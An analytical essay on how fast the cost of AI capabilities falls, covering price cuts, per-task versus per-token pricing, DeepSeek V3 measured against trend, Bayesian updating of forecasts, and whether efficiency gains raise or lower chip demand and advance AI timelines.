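On 30 July 2026, two weeks after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in its newest series, by 80% and the price of the mid-range Terra by 20%. OpenAI said it was passing on efficiency gains (Moyo, 2026, *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 costs amid AI price war*). The day before, it had announced that GPT-5.6 had helped reduce the cost of serving its models by 20% (江, 2026, *OpenAI突然宣布：GPT-5.6大幅降价，2折起售*).

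A 20% saving would fully explain Terra's price cut but only a small part of Luna's. Luna's new price is a fifth of the old one. If the cost of running Luna also fell by 20%, the new price covers that cost only if the original cost was at most a quarter of the original price. So either OpenAI was earning a gross margin of at least 75% on Luna before the cut, or it now sells Luna at a loss, or it found much larger savings for Luna than the ones it announced. An outsider can't tell which from the price. If Roodman and Bye used the reduced price, the cut also accounts for a factor of five in their 725-fold example.

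Liu (2026), in *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices*, links the cuts to competition from Chinese models. The timing fits, and Terra, at $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens, now costs less than K3. But 鞭牛士Bianews' *OpenAI大幅降低两款GPT-5.6模型价格* (2026), relaying a CNBC report, also mentions cost-conscious customers and competition from Google and Microsoft. That month Google had released Gemini 3.6 Flash, which it said cost less per task than K3. Liu adds that Anthropic abandoned a planned price increase for its Sonnet 5 model, which also benefited customers but required no improvement in technology.

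Companies can also hold prices down by running at a loss. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's analysis, Nils Lehr argued that part of the decline may be a subsidy to users, because investors have let AI companies run large losses. He argued that the curve would probably be much flatter if those losses were added to the price, but nobody has published that calculation.

Similar problems affect the best-known price comparison of 2025. DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $15 for o1. Du concludes that o1's premium reflected market power, because no company could profitably offer reasoning at $0.55 if reasoning were inherently expensive. This argument assumes that DeepSeek covered its costs and that the two models cost about the same to run, but list prices can't confirm either.

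Anyone measuring the price of using an open-weight model must also choose which provider's price to use. In their earlier analysis, Gundlach and colleagues noted that developers often charge significantly more for their own open-weight models than independent hosts do. Hosts also trade price against speed, so the lowest price may be for a slower service.

### When a cheaper token makes a dearer task

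Customers pay for a reasoning model's hidden reasoning at the output token price. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports that hidden reasoning made up a median of 94.7% of the cost across the reasoning runs tested. An answer from one model can therefore cost much more than an answer from another with similar token prices.

In spring 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $3.48 per million output tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini cost $4.50. V4 Pro was more expensive for new input, at $1.74 against $0.75, but much cheaper for cached input, which is text the model processed in an earlier step, at $0.0145 against $0.075. The example below compares the two models using invented token counts.

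| | New input | Cached input | Output | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science question, V4 Pro | 1,000 | 0 | 15,000 | $0.054 |
| Science question, GPT-5.4 mini | 1,000 | 0 | 10,000 | $0.046 |
| Long programming task, V4 Pro | 100,000 | 4 million | 40,000 | $0.37 |
| Long programming task, GPT-5.4 mini | 100,000 | 4 million | 40,000 | $0.56 |

On the science question, V4 Pro's output tokens are 23% cheaper, but it uses about 50% more of them, so the answer costs 18% more. On the programming task, the model rereads its earlier work at every step, and V4 Pro costs a third less because its cached input is cheap.

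Such reversals are common. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) cites a study of 336 comparisons between models on particular tasks, in which the model with the lower token price cost more about a third of the time. In *Switchcraft* (2026), Qwen-3.5-9B cost 29% more per query than GPT-5-nano, another very cheap model, even though its input price is the same and its output price is lower.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government body that tests AI models, measured the actual costs of running V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini on seven benchmarks. CAISI (2026) found that V4 Pro was cheaper on five of them, and that it ranged from 53% less expensive than GPT-5.4 mini to 41% more expensive. It concluded that V4 Pro was more cost-efficient than other models of similar capability.

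That conclusion depends heavily on how CAISI chose the comparison. It excluded American models that performed significantly worse than V4 Pro or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. This filter would have removed a model with more expensive tokens even if it used so few that it cost less per task. CAISI also compared costs only on tasks that both models solved, so it left out the cost of failed tasks. And it used DeepSeek's own prices, although other companies can host V4.

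Whether V4 looks like a bargain also depends on which model it is compared with. In DeepSeek's own tests, V4 was about as capable as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which makes its price look very low. In CAISI's broader tests, which included some non-public ones, its capability was much closer to that of GPT-5.4 mini, and the saving over that model was modest and varied by task. A report that a new model costs a fraction as much as its rivals therefore assumes that those rivals are its equals in capability.

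It is less clear how fast the price of complete, real-world tasks is falling. Zhu did not establish a decline in the quality-adjusted price per task. But the token counts in that part of the study came from a single measurement in mid-2026, which Zhu applied to all earlier months, so the study can't rule out a decline. Another commenter on Roodman and Bye's analysis pointed out that companies using AI for open-ended work also pay for retries, automatic checks and a person to approve the result. Those costs probably fall more slowly than the price of answering a test question.

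### The best model keeps getting more expensive

The cost of using the top-scoring model has risen even as older capabilities have become cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it rose between 3× and 18× a year on their three benchmarks, because record scores came from larger models that reasoned for longer. If inference becomes ten times cheaper but the next small improvement requires a hundred times as much inference, setting a record costs ten times as much. Gundlach and colleagues also found that, among the most cost-efficient models, scores on GPQA Diamond improved only about half as fast with spending held constant. Holding it constant made much less difference on the mathematics and software benchmarks.

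Recent list prices show a similar spread. In September 2026 OpenAI charged $168 per million output tokens for GPT-5.2 Pro, nearly three times what it charged for o1 and 140 times the reduced price of Luna. When OpenAI cut the prices of Luna and Terra, it didn't change the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the series. Many customers still pay for stronger models. In August, eight of the ten most-used models by tokens on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models, were Chinese, according to Liu. But Chinese models took the largest share of spending in only seven of nearly 30 task categories.

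The premium for a particular level of performance may not last long. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5 in July, and Opus 5 matched Fable 5 on coding and office work at half the price. That is at least as fast as the early pace Roodman and Bye found, 75× a year, at which prices halve about every two months.

Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, has argued that high inference costs will be a lasting economic burden because developers can't spread them over many users, as they can with training costs. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the burden might not persist, because the cost of reaching any given capability falls so fast. Epoch AI is probably right about each capability, which tends to become affordable within a year or two. But customers who always want the newest capabilities will keep paying high prices. A forecast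 of when AI can do a job should also allow for some delay before it can do the job cheaply.

### What a price cut alone can tell a forecaster

A price cut is direct evidence that more people can afford a capability, at least while the price lasts. It is much weaker evidence of technical progress, especially when a company cuts the price of a closed model it already sells. The model hasn't changed, so the saving must come from cheaper serving, a lower margin or a subsidy. A forecaster can't infer from any of these what the model cost to train.

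A low price for an open-weight model is better evidence of what the model costs to run if several independent hosts offer that price over many months. These companies have little reason to keep selling someone else's model at a loss, so their lowest price is a rough upper limit on the running cost. To estimate the price per task, the forecaster also needs to know how many tokens the model uses per task.

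The size of the drop also has to be compared with the trend. At 13× a year, the price of a given score falls tenfold in about 11 months, and at 5× a year it takes 17 months. When a model has only just reached a level, the price of that level falls at 75× a year, so a tenfold drop takes six and a half months. A new model that does a task for a tenth of the price of last year's leading model is therefore roughly in line with the trend. A tenfold drop within a few weeks would be much faster, but the example of Luna suggests checking for a commercial explanation before concluding that there has been a technical breakthrough.

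## How far should one cost drop move a forecaster's estimate?

The cost of a fixed capability level falls every year, so a forecaster should react only to the part of a drop that the trend doesn't already predict. The predicted part depends on three numbers:

*expected drop = (yearly factor)^(years between the two models) × shortfall*

The yearly factor is how fast costs normally fall. The shortfall is the extra saving a developer gets by building a weaker model than the one in the comparison. It is 1 if the two models are equally capable, 2 if half the compute would have been enough for the newer model's performance, and below 1 if the newer model is stronger. The surprise is the observed drop divided by the expected drop. A surprise close to 1 means the drop was on trend, and only a surprise well above 1 gives new information about costs.

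### Was V3 on trend?

Amodei ran this test on DeepSeek's V3 in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025). He guessed that costs fall about 4× a year, and said that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months earlier. At that rate, costs would have dropped 2.8× to 4× in that time. He also judged V3 to be worse than the leading American models by a factor of about 2 in compute, which raises the expected drop to roughly 6× to 8×.

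Amodei gave no exact cost for Sonnet. If it was $30 million, V3's reported $5.6 million was 5.4 times cheaper, a slightly smaller drop than the trend predicts. Compared with a $100 million model, V3 would have been 18 times cheaper. The table shows the same test for both baselines and adds two other yearly factors, the older estimate of 3× and the 10× that Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes as possible.

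| Yearly factor | Expected drop | Surprise, $30 million baseline | Surprise, $100 million baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 4.6× to 6× | 0.9 to 1.2 | 3.0 to 3.9 |
| 4× | 5.7× to 8× | 0.7 to 0.9 | 2.2 to 3.2 |
| 10× | 11× to 20× | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.9 to 1.6 |

The choice of baseline matters more than the choice of trend. With the $30 million baseline, V3's cost is unremarkable at every rate. With the $100 million baseline, V3 is two to four times cheaper than expected at the lower rates and about normal at 10×. Comparing V3's final run with a $1 billion company budget would make it look more than 20 times cheaper than expected at 4× a year.

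Published trends mostly follow the cheapest model to reach each capability level, so the baseline for a cost drop should be the cheapest earlier model at the same level. That makes Meta's Llama 3.1 405B a poor baseline for V3, although others, including the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whom Willison quotes, compared the two. Llama took 11 times the chip-hours, while the trend predicts a drop of only 1.8× over the five months between the releases. By that comparison, the drop was at least six times as large as predicted.

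Two of Amodei's other inputs are open to question. He counted the months from Sonnet to January, when he was writing, but DeepSeek trained V3 in November and December, 7 to 10 months after Sonnet. The shorter gap lowers the expected drop to between 4.5× and 6.3×. V3 is still about on trend if the baseline is $30 million.

The shortfall of 2 is harder to defend. *DeepSeek Ups the Open Weights Ante* reported that V3 beat GPT-4o on key benchmarks. Epoch AI scores V3 at 133.1 on the ECI, its index of model capability, compared with 130.0 for the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 134.3 for the October version. The relation between compute and capability in the Rosetta Stone paper implies that doubling training compute adds roughly 2.6 points. That puts V3's shortfall at a factor of about 1.4 against the October version and 0.4 against the June one. With a $30 million baseline and a trend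 of 4× a year over 9 to 12 months, the surprise is 1.0 to 1.4 using the October version and 3 to 4 using the June one.

We can't tell from the index which is right. Its 90% interval for V3 runs from 128.6 to 135.6, and Amodei said that Sonnet remained much better at real-world coding, which benchmarks may not capture well. His conclusion that V3 was "on-trend at best" is more confident than this evidence justifies. V3 was probably between on trend and a few times cheaper than expected, far less than the several-hundredfold saving in the headlines.

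The test covers only costs, but a release can also be informative in other ways. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said the real change was that one Chinese company had joined the three to five American companies that could build models at or near the frontier.

### How much to revise the trend

If a drop is larger than expected, a forecaster can use Bayes' rule to calculate how far to move their estimate, given how confident they were in the old trend and how noisy a single observation is. Because cost factors multiply, the calculation uses base-10 logarithms, in which 4× becomes 0.60 and 9× becomes 0.95.

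The forecaster starts with a best guess of 0.60 and a spread (standard deviation) of 0.25. This corresponds to being 80% sure that the yearly factor is between about 1.9× and 8.3×. One pair of models, a year apart, then shows a drop of 9× after adjusting for capability. The forecaster gives such an observation a spread of 0.4, meaning that a single pair can easily be off by a factor of 2.5 in either direction. Both spreads are assumptions. The new estimate is a weighted average:

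*weight on the observation = 0.25² ÷ (0.25² + 0.4²) = 0.28*

*new estimate = 0.60 + 0.28 × (0.95 − 0.60) = 0.70*

Since 10^0.70 is about 5, the estimate moves from 4× to 5× a year. A tenfold drop would then take 17 months instead of 20.

The 9× adjusted drop in this example comes from the dramatic reading of V3, which assumes a $100 million baseline, a shortfall of 2 and a gap of one year. With the $30 million baseline, the adjusted drop is only 2.7×, and the same forecaster should lower the estimate to about 3.6×.

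The next table shows how the estimate after a 9× drop depends on the two spreads.

| Spread of the initial guess | Observation spread 0.2 | Observation spread 0.4 | Observation spread 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 (confident) | 5.3× | 4.4× | 4.2× |
| 0.25 | 6.5× | 5.0× | 4.5× |
| 0.50 (very unsure) | 8.0× | 6.5× | 5.6× |

A forecaster should come close to adopting 9× as the new rate only if they were very unsure of the trend and trust the observation. An observation spread as small as 0.2 would be hard to justify for a case like V3, since the two baselines alone differ by 0.5 on this scale.

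The initial best guess matters too. Anson Ho estimated for Epoch AI a drop of 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. On a base-10 log scale, that is a starting point of 1.0 and a spread of about 0.55. A forecaster who started there would find a 9× drop in a year slightly smaller than expected and lower the estimate to 9.3×.

Forecasters should be more cautious about drops measured over short periods. A ninefold drop in three months equals more than 6,500× a year, but converting it to a yearly rate magnifies any error in the comparison just as much. If the error in the measured drop is as large as before, the spread on the yearly rate becomes 1.6 and the estimate moves only to about 4.7×, less than it would for the same drop over a full year.

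Several independent surprises should move an estimate more than a single one. Four independent observations of 9× would move the original forecaster from 4× to 6.5×. But four models that use the same published technique, or the same teacher model, are closer to one observation.

### A lower cost or a faster fall

A surprising drop could mean that costs have taken a one-time step down and will keep falling at the old rate, or that they will now fall faster. A forecaster can't tell which on the day of the release. The example below follows the cost of a capability that starts at $100 million.

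| | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend, 4× a year | $25 million | $6.3 million | $390,000 |
| One-time 9× drop, then 4× a year | $11 million | $2.8 million | $170,000 |
| New trend, 9× a year | $11 million | $1.2 million | $15,000 |

The one-time step leaves costs permanently 2.25 times lower than the old forecast, or about seven months ahead of it, while the faster trend makes them 26 times lower after four years. Most alarming conclusions people draw from a cost drop assume the faster trend.

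Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied how such surprises played out for 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer. They modelled costs as a random walk with drift:

*log cost this year = log cost last year + drift + shock*

The drift is the steady yearly fall in cost, and the shock is the rest of that year's change. In this model a shock lasts, so next year's forecast starts from the new, lower cost and applies the same drift, with no return to the old trend line. Farmer and Lafond tested the model by making forecasts from many past dates, using only the data available at each date, and comparing them with what happened. The model predicted the size of its own errors well, and on average it was more accurate than the usual method of fitting a straight line to log costs, especially over short periods.

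They estimated the drift as the total change over the past *m* years divided by *m*, so one shock moves it by only 1/*m* of the shock's size. After four years of 4× cost drops and one of 9×, the estimate is 4.7× a year. With 15 years of 4× drops before the 9× year, it is 4.2×. Longer histories gave better forecasts, up to the 16 years they tested in detail, as one would expect if the underlying rates were fairly stable.

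They also found that a year of unusually fast improvement tended to precede another, which supports a slightly larger reaction. Depending on how they estimated this effect, a forecaster who saw a 9× year on a 4× trend would expect 4.9× to 6.7× the following year, and 4× after that. They warn that their data series are too short to measure the effect well for any single technology.

AI is also outside the range of their evidence. The fastest cost decline in the sample was DNA sequencing's, at about 2.3× a year. Technologies whose costs fell faster also had noisier costs, and extending that pattern to a decline of 4× a year gives yearly shocks with a spread of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 on the base-10 scale. The 0.4 in the Bayesian example is in the middle of that range, before adding any error from badly reported costs.

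### How often trends really break

Farmer and Lafond say that trends sometimes break, though not often enough to make forecasting useless. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for the most extreme breaks. It examined 38 technological trends and found ten events that each clearly brought more than a century of progress at the previous rate in one step (Grace 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*). For example, the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. Over roughly the previous thousand years, explosives had improved from about 0.5 to 2 on that measure.

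Such jumps occurred at a rate of about 0.1% per trend per year and accounted for 14% of all progress. Both figures are probably too high for a typical technology, since the group picked many of the trends because it suspected they contained jumps. An advance's fame was a poor guide to whether it had caused a jump. Penicillin caused no measurable jump in the trends for syphilis, and AlexNet, the 2012 program that made neural networks the standard way to recognise images, was only a few years ahead of a short trend.

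However, the 0.1% is not a base rate for events like V3, because it covers only much larger jumps. The group ignored any jump smaller than ten years of progress, which at 4× a year would be a millionfold drop in cost. A ninefold drop in one year is only seven months ahead of that trend. Surprises of that size may be common, but the study wasn't designed to count them.

Its finding about rates is more relevant. In 15 of the 38 trends, progress sped up or slowed down sharply at least once, and in 14 of those 15, at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a forecaster should take a change of rate more seriously after a very large surprise than the random walk implies.

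The simple Bayesian calculation can't reflect this, because a single bell curve pulls even extreme observations back towards the old trend. One remedy is to allow for a break in the trend. Suppose there is a 5% chance that this year is a break year, in which a typical drop is 25× instead of 4×, with the same total uncertainty around both. A 9× drop leaves the probability of a break almost unchanged, at 4%. A 30× drop raises it to 23%, and a 100× drop to 66%. The 5% and the 25× are invented, but for most reasonable choices, only an enormous drop is strong evidence of a break.

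### Why the drops people hear about are extreme

All these calculations assume the forecaster picked the observation at random, but people hear about a model because its cost is startling. Epoch AI's index lists about 40 models from the first half of 2026, and few made headlines for being cheap.

Selection of this kind can make an ordinary trend look like a breakthrough. Suppose costs fall exactly 4× a year, and 20 developers each release a model whose apparent drop varies around that rate with the same spread of 0.4. The largest apparent drop among the 20 will typically be about 22× a year, and the largest among five will typically be about 12×. A forecaster who sees only the largest drop should compare it with these figures instead of 4×, and a 9× drop would then be unsurprising.

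Attention to a cost drop can also come late. When chip shares fell after R1's release, V3's training cost had been public for a month, and investors had no new cost figure to react to. Amodei thought V3 was the real innovation and suspected that R1 drew so much interest partly because it was the first model to show users its reasoning.

Developers also choose which numbers to publish. According to Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, AI companies usually boast about how much compute they have, partly to attract researchers. A Chinese company under export controls has more reason to advertise how much it can do with little. Even an accurate cost for the final training run can mislead, because it leaves out most of the spending.

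Before updating, forecasters can adjust a reported drop for costs included in only one of the two figures being compared. If such costs might account for a factor of two in a reported 9× drop, the adjusted drop is 4.5×. The estimate then moves from 4× to 4.1×, which is practically no change.

### Reasoning models as a real break

A forecaster who explained away every surprise would have missed the most important recent one, OpenAI's o1. It was the first reasoning model and appeared in preview in September 2024. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates how much more pre-training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. The analysis fits a curve relating compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's earlier models, finds the compute that corresponds to o1's score, and divides it by GPT-4o's compute. The result is about 9× on GPQA Diamond and around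 10× across the science and mathematics tests, plausibly more than the Transformer contributed on those benchmarks.

The estimate is rough, ranging from 1× to 100× for Anthropic's models. About half of the gain, on a log scale, came from letting the model reason for longer before answering. Around a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI checked showed essentially no improvement.

Later data suggest that both the level and the rate changed. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), separate straight lines for reasoning and other models gave the best predictions on three of four measures. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. On the ECI, the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the best other models. The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML programming tasks, showed no acceleration. The other three rely heavily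 on mathematics and programming, where a program can check answers automatically, so the speed-up may cover a narrower range of tasks than it appears to.

The on-trend test would have given an early hint of the break. The full version of o1 came out seven months after GPT-4o, so at 4× a year the expected gain was a little over 2×, and the surprise on GPQA was about 4. The comparison was also cleaner than the one for V3, because both models came from the same company and o1 probably used less than 20% more training compute than GPT-4o, so the result didn't depend on someone's choice of baseline.

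Replication gave stronger evidence. By the end of February 2025, DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic had all released reasoning models that score above o1-preview on the ECI, so the gain was unlikely to have come from something peculiar to OpenAI. R1 was therefore important evidence, but more because it confirmed OpenAI's method than because it lowered the cost. Amodei attributed its low cost to the method being new, since spending $1 million on reinforcement learning instead of $100,000 was still enough for huge gains. He expected that stage to end quickly.

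The change in rate took longer to see. Starting from o1's score of 142.7 in December 2024, the old pace of 6 points a year would have put the best model at about 144.4 by the end of March 2025, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6. Two weeks later OpenAI's o3 scored 147.1, almost exactly in line with a pace of 14 points a year. The change became clearer only in August, when GPT-5 scored 150.0, well above the 146.5 expected at the slower pace. Forecasters at the time didn't have these scores, since Epoch AI built the index later.

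Analysts had trouble dating the break even in hindsight. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dated the acceleration on the ECI to April 2024, five months before o1-preview. It also found a smaller acceleration in October 2024 on a measure from the evaluation group METR, which tracks the length of tasks AI can complete by how long they take a person. In a discussion of that measure, *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, one participant's estimates of the break ranged from the start of 2023 to May 2024, with a median in April 2024. If the trend sped up before reasoning models existed, they can't be the whole explanation. Fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models doesn't require an exact date, but it assumes that reasoning is the relevant difference.

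A forecaster could have been fairly confident of a one-time gain by early 2025, within about six months of o1-preview's release, but would have needed to wait most of a year after the release to be confident that the trend had sped up.

### A checklist for the next cost drop

1. Find out what the reported figure covers, and compare it only with a figure that covers the same things.
2. Use the cheapest earlier model at that capability level as the baseline, and count the time from one training run to the other.
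3. Adjust for any difference in capability, using a broad set of tests.
4. Divide the observed drop by the expected one, at a low, a middle and a high yearly factor. If the surprise is close to 1 at the middle rate, leave the forecast alone.
5. Ask how many other releases could have made the same headline, and discount the surprise accordingly.
6. Lower the forecast cost of that capability by whatever surprise is left, but move the yearly rate only about a quarter of the way, in logarithms, towards the observed one.
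7. Watch for other developers to repeat the gain across many tests, and adopt a much faster rate only if later models keep beating the old trend.

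## Do cost drops bring advanced AI sooner or reduce the demand for chips?

Spending on chips and data centres has grown enormously since January 2025, and the prediction that cheaper models would reduce it has so far been wrong. Greater efficiency brings advanced AI closer, but most forecasts already include continued falls in cost, and an ordinary cost drop justifies moving them by only a few months.

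### The sell-off and the spending that followed

On 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, Nvidia's shares fell by just under 17%. The company lost $592.7 billion of market value, a one-day record, according to Dawn's *Chinese DeepSeek sparks global AI sell-off, Nvidia loses about $593bn of value* (2025). The Nasdaq fell 3.1%. Fortune (2025) reported that shares fell more than 19% at the chip designer Broadcom, more than 15% at the chipmaker TSMC, and nearly 8% at its supplier ASML.

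The biggest buyers of AI chips went on to spend far more. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) counts over $210 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft in the third quarter of 2026. Its growth rates imply about $114 billion in the same quarter of 2025 and an average of about $63 billion a quarter in 2024. The four companies plan to spend $720–740 billion in all of 2026, nearly three times the 2024 level (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*). Only part of this pays for chips. Google said about 65% of its third-quarter investment in technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, and the rest on data centres.

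AI developers' own spending on compute grew too. Anthropic spent more on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. The half-year total was 55% of its revenue for the period, which EconoTimes puts at $16.3 billion. Its prospectus includes plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI planned to roughly triple its compute spending in 2026.

Markets fell again after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, but in a different pattern. *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* (Gordon, 2026) reports that TSMC fell 7% the next day, despite a 77% rise in quarterly operating profit, while Nvidia was down only 1.2% by early afternoon. SoftBank, which investors often treat as a stand-in for OpenAI, fell 9%, and Z.ai, a Chinese rival of Moonshot, fell almost 30%. Investors seem to have feared competition among AI developers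 more than lower demand for chips. However, the moves are hard to interpret because a sell-off in chip shares was already under way.

The release didn't lead the four large buyers to cut their spending plans much. Their combined spending guidance for 2026 rose from at least $640 billion in January to $720–745 billion in July, and by October only the top of that range had fallen, to $740 billion. Microsoft had lowered its forecast because other companies delivered capacity late, which is a supply problem.

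### When greater efficiency raises spending

According to *DeepSeek Panic at the App Store*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, reacted to the January sell-off with "Jevons paradox strikes again!" In the 1860s, the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because people found so many new uses for cheaper steam power. The paradox is an extreme case of a rebound effect, in which people use a technology more when it becomes more efficient.

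The analogy is weaker than its popularity suggests. In an essay written soon after R1's release, Epoch AI points out that most studies of modern energy markets find that the rebound in use is too small to cancel the savings from greater efficiency. Better fuel economy, for example, mostly reduces what drivers spend on fuel. More efficient use of water, however, has often increased total consumption. No economic law determines which pattern AI will follow.

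The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly buyers shift towards a product when it becomes cheaper relative to everything else. In the standard textbook model, with elasticity *σ*:

*spending on AI ÷ spending on everything else = constant × (relative price of AI)^(1 − σ)*

Suppose better methods cut the computation each AI service needs by a factor of ten, and providers pass the whole saving on to customers. The table shows what happens relative to the rest of the economy if chip prices stay the same.

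| Elasticity | AI services bought | Spending on AI, and chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as many | 0.32 times as much |
| 1 | 10 times as many | no change |
| 1.5 | 32 times as many | 3.2 times as much |

People use more AI in all three cases, but the demand for chips rises only if the elasticity is above 1. The saving also has to reach customers through lower prices. If a provider keeps it as profit, customers have no reason to buy more, and the provider needs fewer chips to serve them.

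Developers have a separate reason to spend more on training, because the performance effect makes larger runs more attractive. Epoch AI argues that V3's main innovations should still help at unprecedented scales. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown made a similar point at the time, calling algorithmic breakthroughs and scaling "complementary, not in competition" (quoted in *DeepSeek Lemon, It's Wednesday*). Savings from distillation give much less of this incentive, because they mostly help followers.

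R1 was also an odd reason to sell chip shares, because reasoning models need far more computation to run than models that answer immediately. Cheap training could make reasoning models common and so increase the total demand for chips.

### Could the demand for AI become saturated?

The history of computing suggests that the elasticity can change. According to Epoch AI, the inflation-adjusted cost of computation fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. Spending on computers rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of American GDP in 2000, which is consistent with an elasticity above 1. Hardware kept getting cheaper after the dot-com crash, but computing's share of GDP fell to about 0.6% by the time the essay appeared. One likely reason is that most people already had the devices they wanted, and a second phone adds little even if it is cheap.

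AI could follow the same pattern. If models stayed at the level of chatbots, nearly everyone would eventually have a good one, and halving the computation per answer would then cut total computation nearly in half. The essay predicts a different outcome because AI may be able to replace human labour, and economies spend far more on labour than on computers. American workers receive about 60% of GDP. If AI could do all their work, and businesses spent as much on computing as they now spend on wages, computing's share of GDP would rise a hundredfold. This is an upper-end scenario that depends on AI becoming able to do most jobs, and a cheap copy of last year's model is little evidence that it will.

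The effect of efficiency gains on chip demand depends on how much valuable work remains for better or cheaper AI to do. Forecasters who expect capabilities to level off soon should expect these gains to reduce chip demand eventually, while those who expect AI to automate much more work should expect them to increase it.

### What two years of rising spending can't prove

Spending has risen, as we would expect if the rebound were strong. But it could also have risen despite the efficiency gains, because models became more capable, revenue grew, and companies were afraid of falling behind their rivals. To measure the rebound, we would need to know how much companies would have spent if DeepSeek and others had not found cheaper methods, which nobody can observe.

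The longer record has the same weakness. Epoch AI notes that spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while algorithms were improving rapidly, and takes this as direct evidence against the idea that efficiency reduces spending. This refutes the claim that efficiency gains must lower total spending, but it doesn't show whether spending would have grown faster or slower with less efficient algorithms. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that the installed computing power of Nvidia chips has doubled about every ten months since 2020. That trend began well before V3, so something else must explain it.

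Companies' plans are slightly more informative. Meta told investors in October 2026 that it expected to make its Muse AI more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, according to Fitzgerald. It also raised the low end of its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion. Meta evidently doesn't expect the efficiency gain to leave it with too many chips, though it may be wrong.

A fall in spending would also be ambiguous. The four large buyers' combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, fell 70% in a year to $62 billion. If they cut their budgets in 2027, the cause could be a shortage of money, disappointing revenue or a lack of electricity, so the cuts would not necessarily mean that the investors who sold in January 2025 were right about efficiency.

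### Counting a cost drop only once

The belief that cheap models bring advanced AI sooner rests on effective compute (training compute multiplied by efficiency). Many forecasting models estimate how much effective compute a milestone requires and then project when developers will have it. Each year's growth is the product of two factors:

*growth in effective compute = growth in training compute × algorithmic progress*

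If training compute grows 4.1× a year and algorithmic efficiency improves 4× a year, effective compute grows 16.4× a year. A thousandfold gain then takes log(1,000) ÷ log(16.4) = 2.47 years, or just under 30 months.

Suppose a model now appears that matches a year-old one with a quarter of the training compute. The forecast already included a fourfold improvement over that year, so it should not change. Multiplying effective compute by four and bringing the thousandfold gain forward by six months would count the same improvement twice. The table compares this case with the revisions that a larger drop might justify.

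| What the forecaster concludes | Yearly growth in effective compute | Time to a thousandfold gain | Months sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drop was on trend | 16.4× | 29.6 months | 0 |
| Algorithmic progress is 5× a year, not 4× | 20.5× | 27.4 months | 2.2 |
| A one-time extra gain of 2.25×, then 4× a year as before | 16.4× | 26.2 months | 3.5 |
| Algorithmic progress is now 9× a year | 36.9× | 23.0 months | 6.7 |

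After seeing a ninefold drop in one year, a moderately confident forecaster would revise the rate from 4× to 5×, which brings the thousandfold gain forward by about two months. Even fully accepting the new rate of 9× would bring it forward by less than seven months, because training compute was already providing about half of the growth (in logarithms) and its rate hasn't changed.

The shift is smaller if part of the drop came from distillation or from methods that leading developers were already using. It is larger if training compute grows more slowly. With compute growing only 2× a year, the same revision from 4× to 5× would bring the thousandfold gain forward by 3.9 months instead of 2.2, because better methods would account for more of that gain.

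Errors in the assumed rate matter much more over decades. Ajeya Cotra's "bioanchors" model, one of the best-known forecasts of transformative AI, originally gave a median date of around 2050. According to Epoch AI, the writer Scott Alexander argued that this may have been more than a decade too late because Cotra had underestimated progress in algorithms and data. One cheap model could not reveal an error like that, though a long series of measurements could.

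### When AI speeds up AI research

The calculation above assumes that algorithmic progress happens at a steady rate, no matter how capable AI becomes. A cost drop would matter much more if it showed that AI systems were speeding up the research, because better AI would then find further improvements faster.

A low training cost is poor evidence of this on its own, because distillation, better data and ordinary engineering can also lower it. The developer would have to show that AI did much of the work. The 20% cut in OpenAI's serving costs, which GPT-5.6 helped achieve, is a small example. Measuring how much AI helps programmers gives more direct evidence. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, merged code representing very high effort on about 2% of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8% a year later.

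Estimates of the overall speed-up vary widely. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the forecasters behind the *AI 2027* scenario, cites surveys in which Anthropic's staff put their coding speed-up at 1.25× and, seven months later, at 4×. The forecasters suspect that the staff overestimate their speed-up. An experiment by METR found a speed-up of only 1.04× to 1.2×, but METR considers this too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

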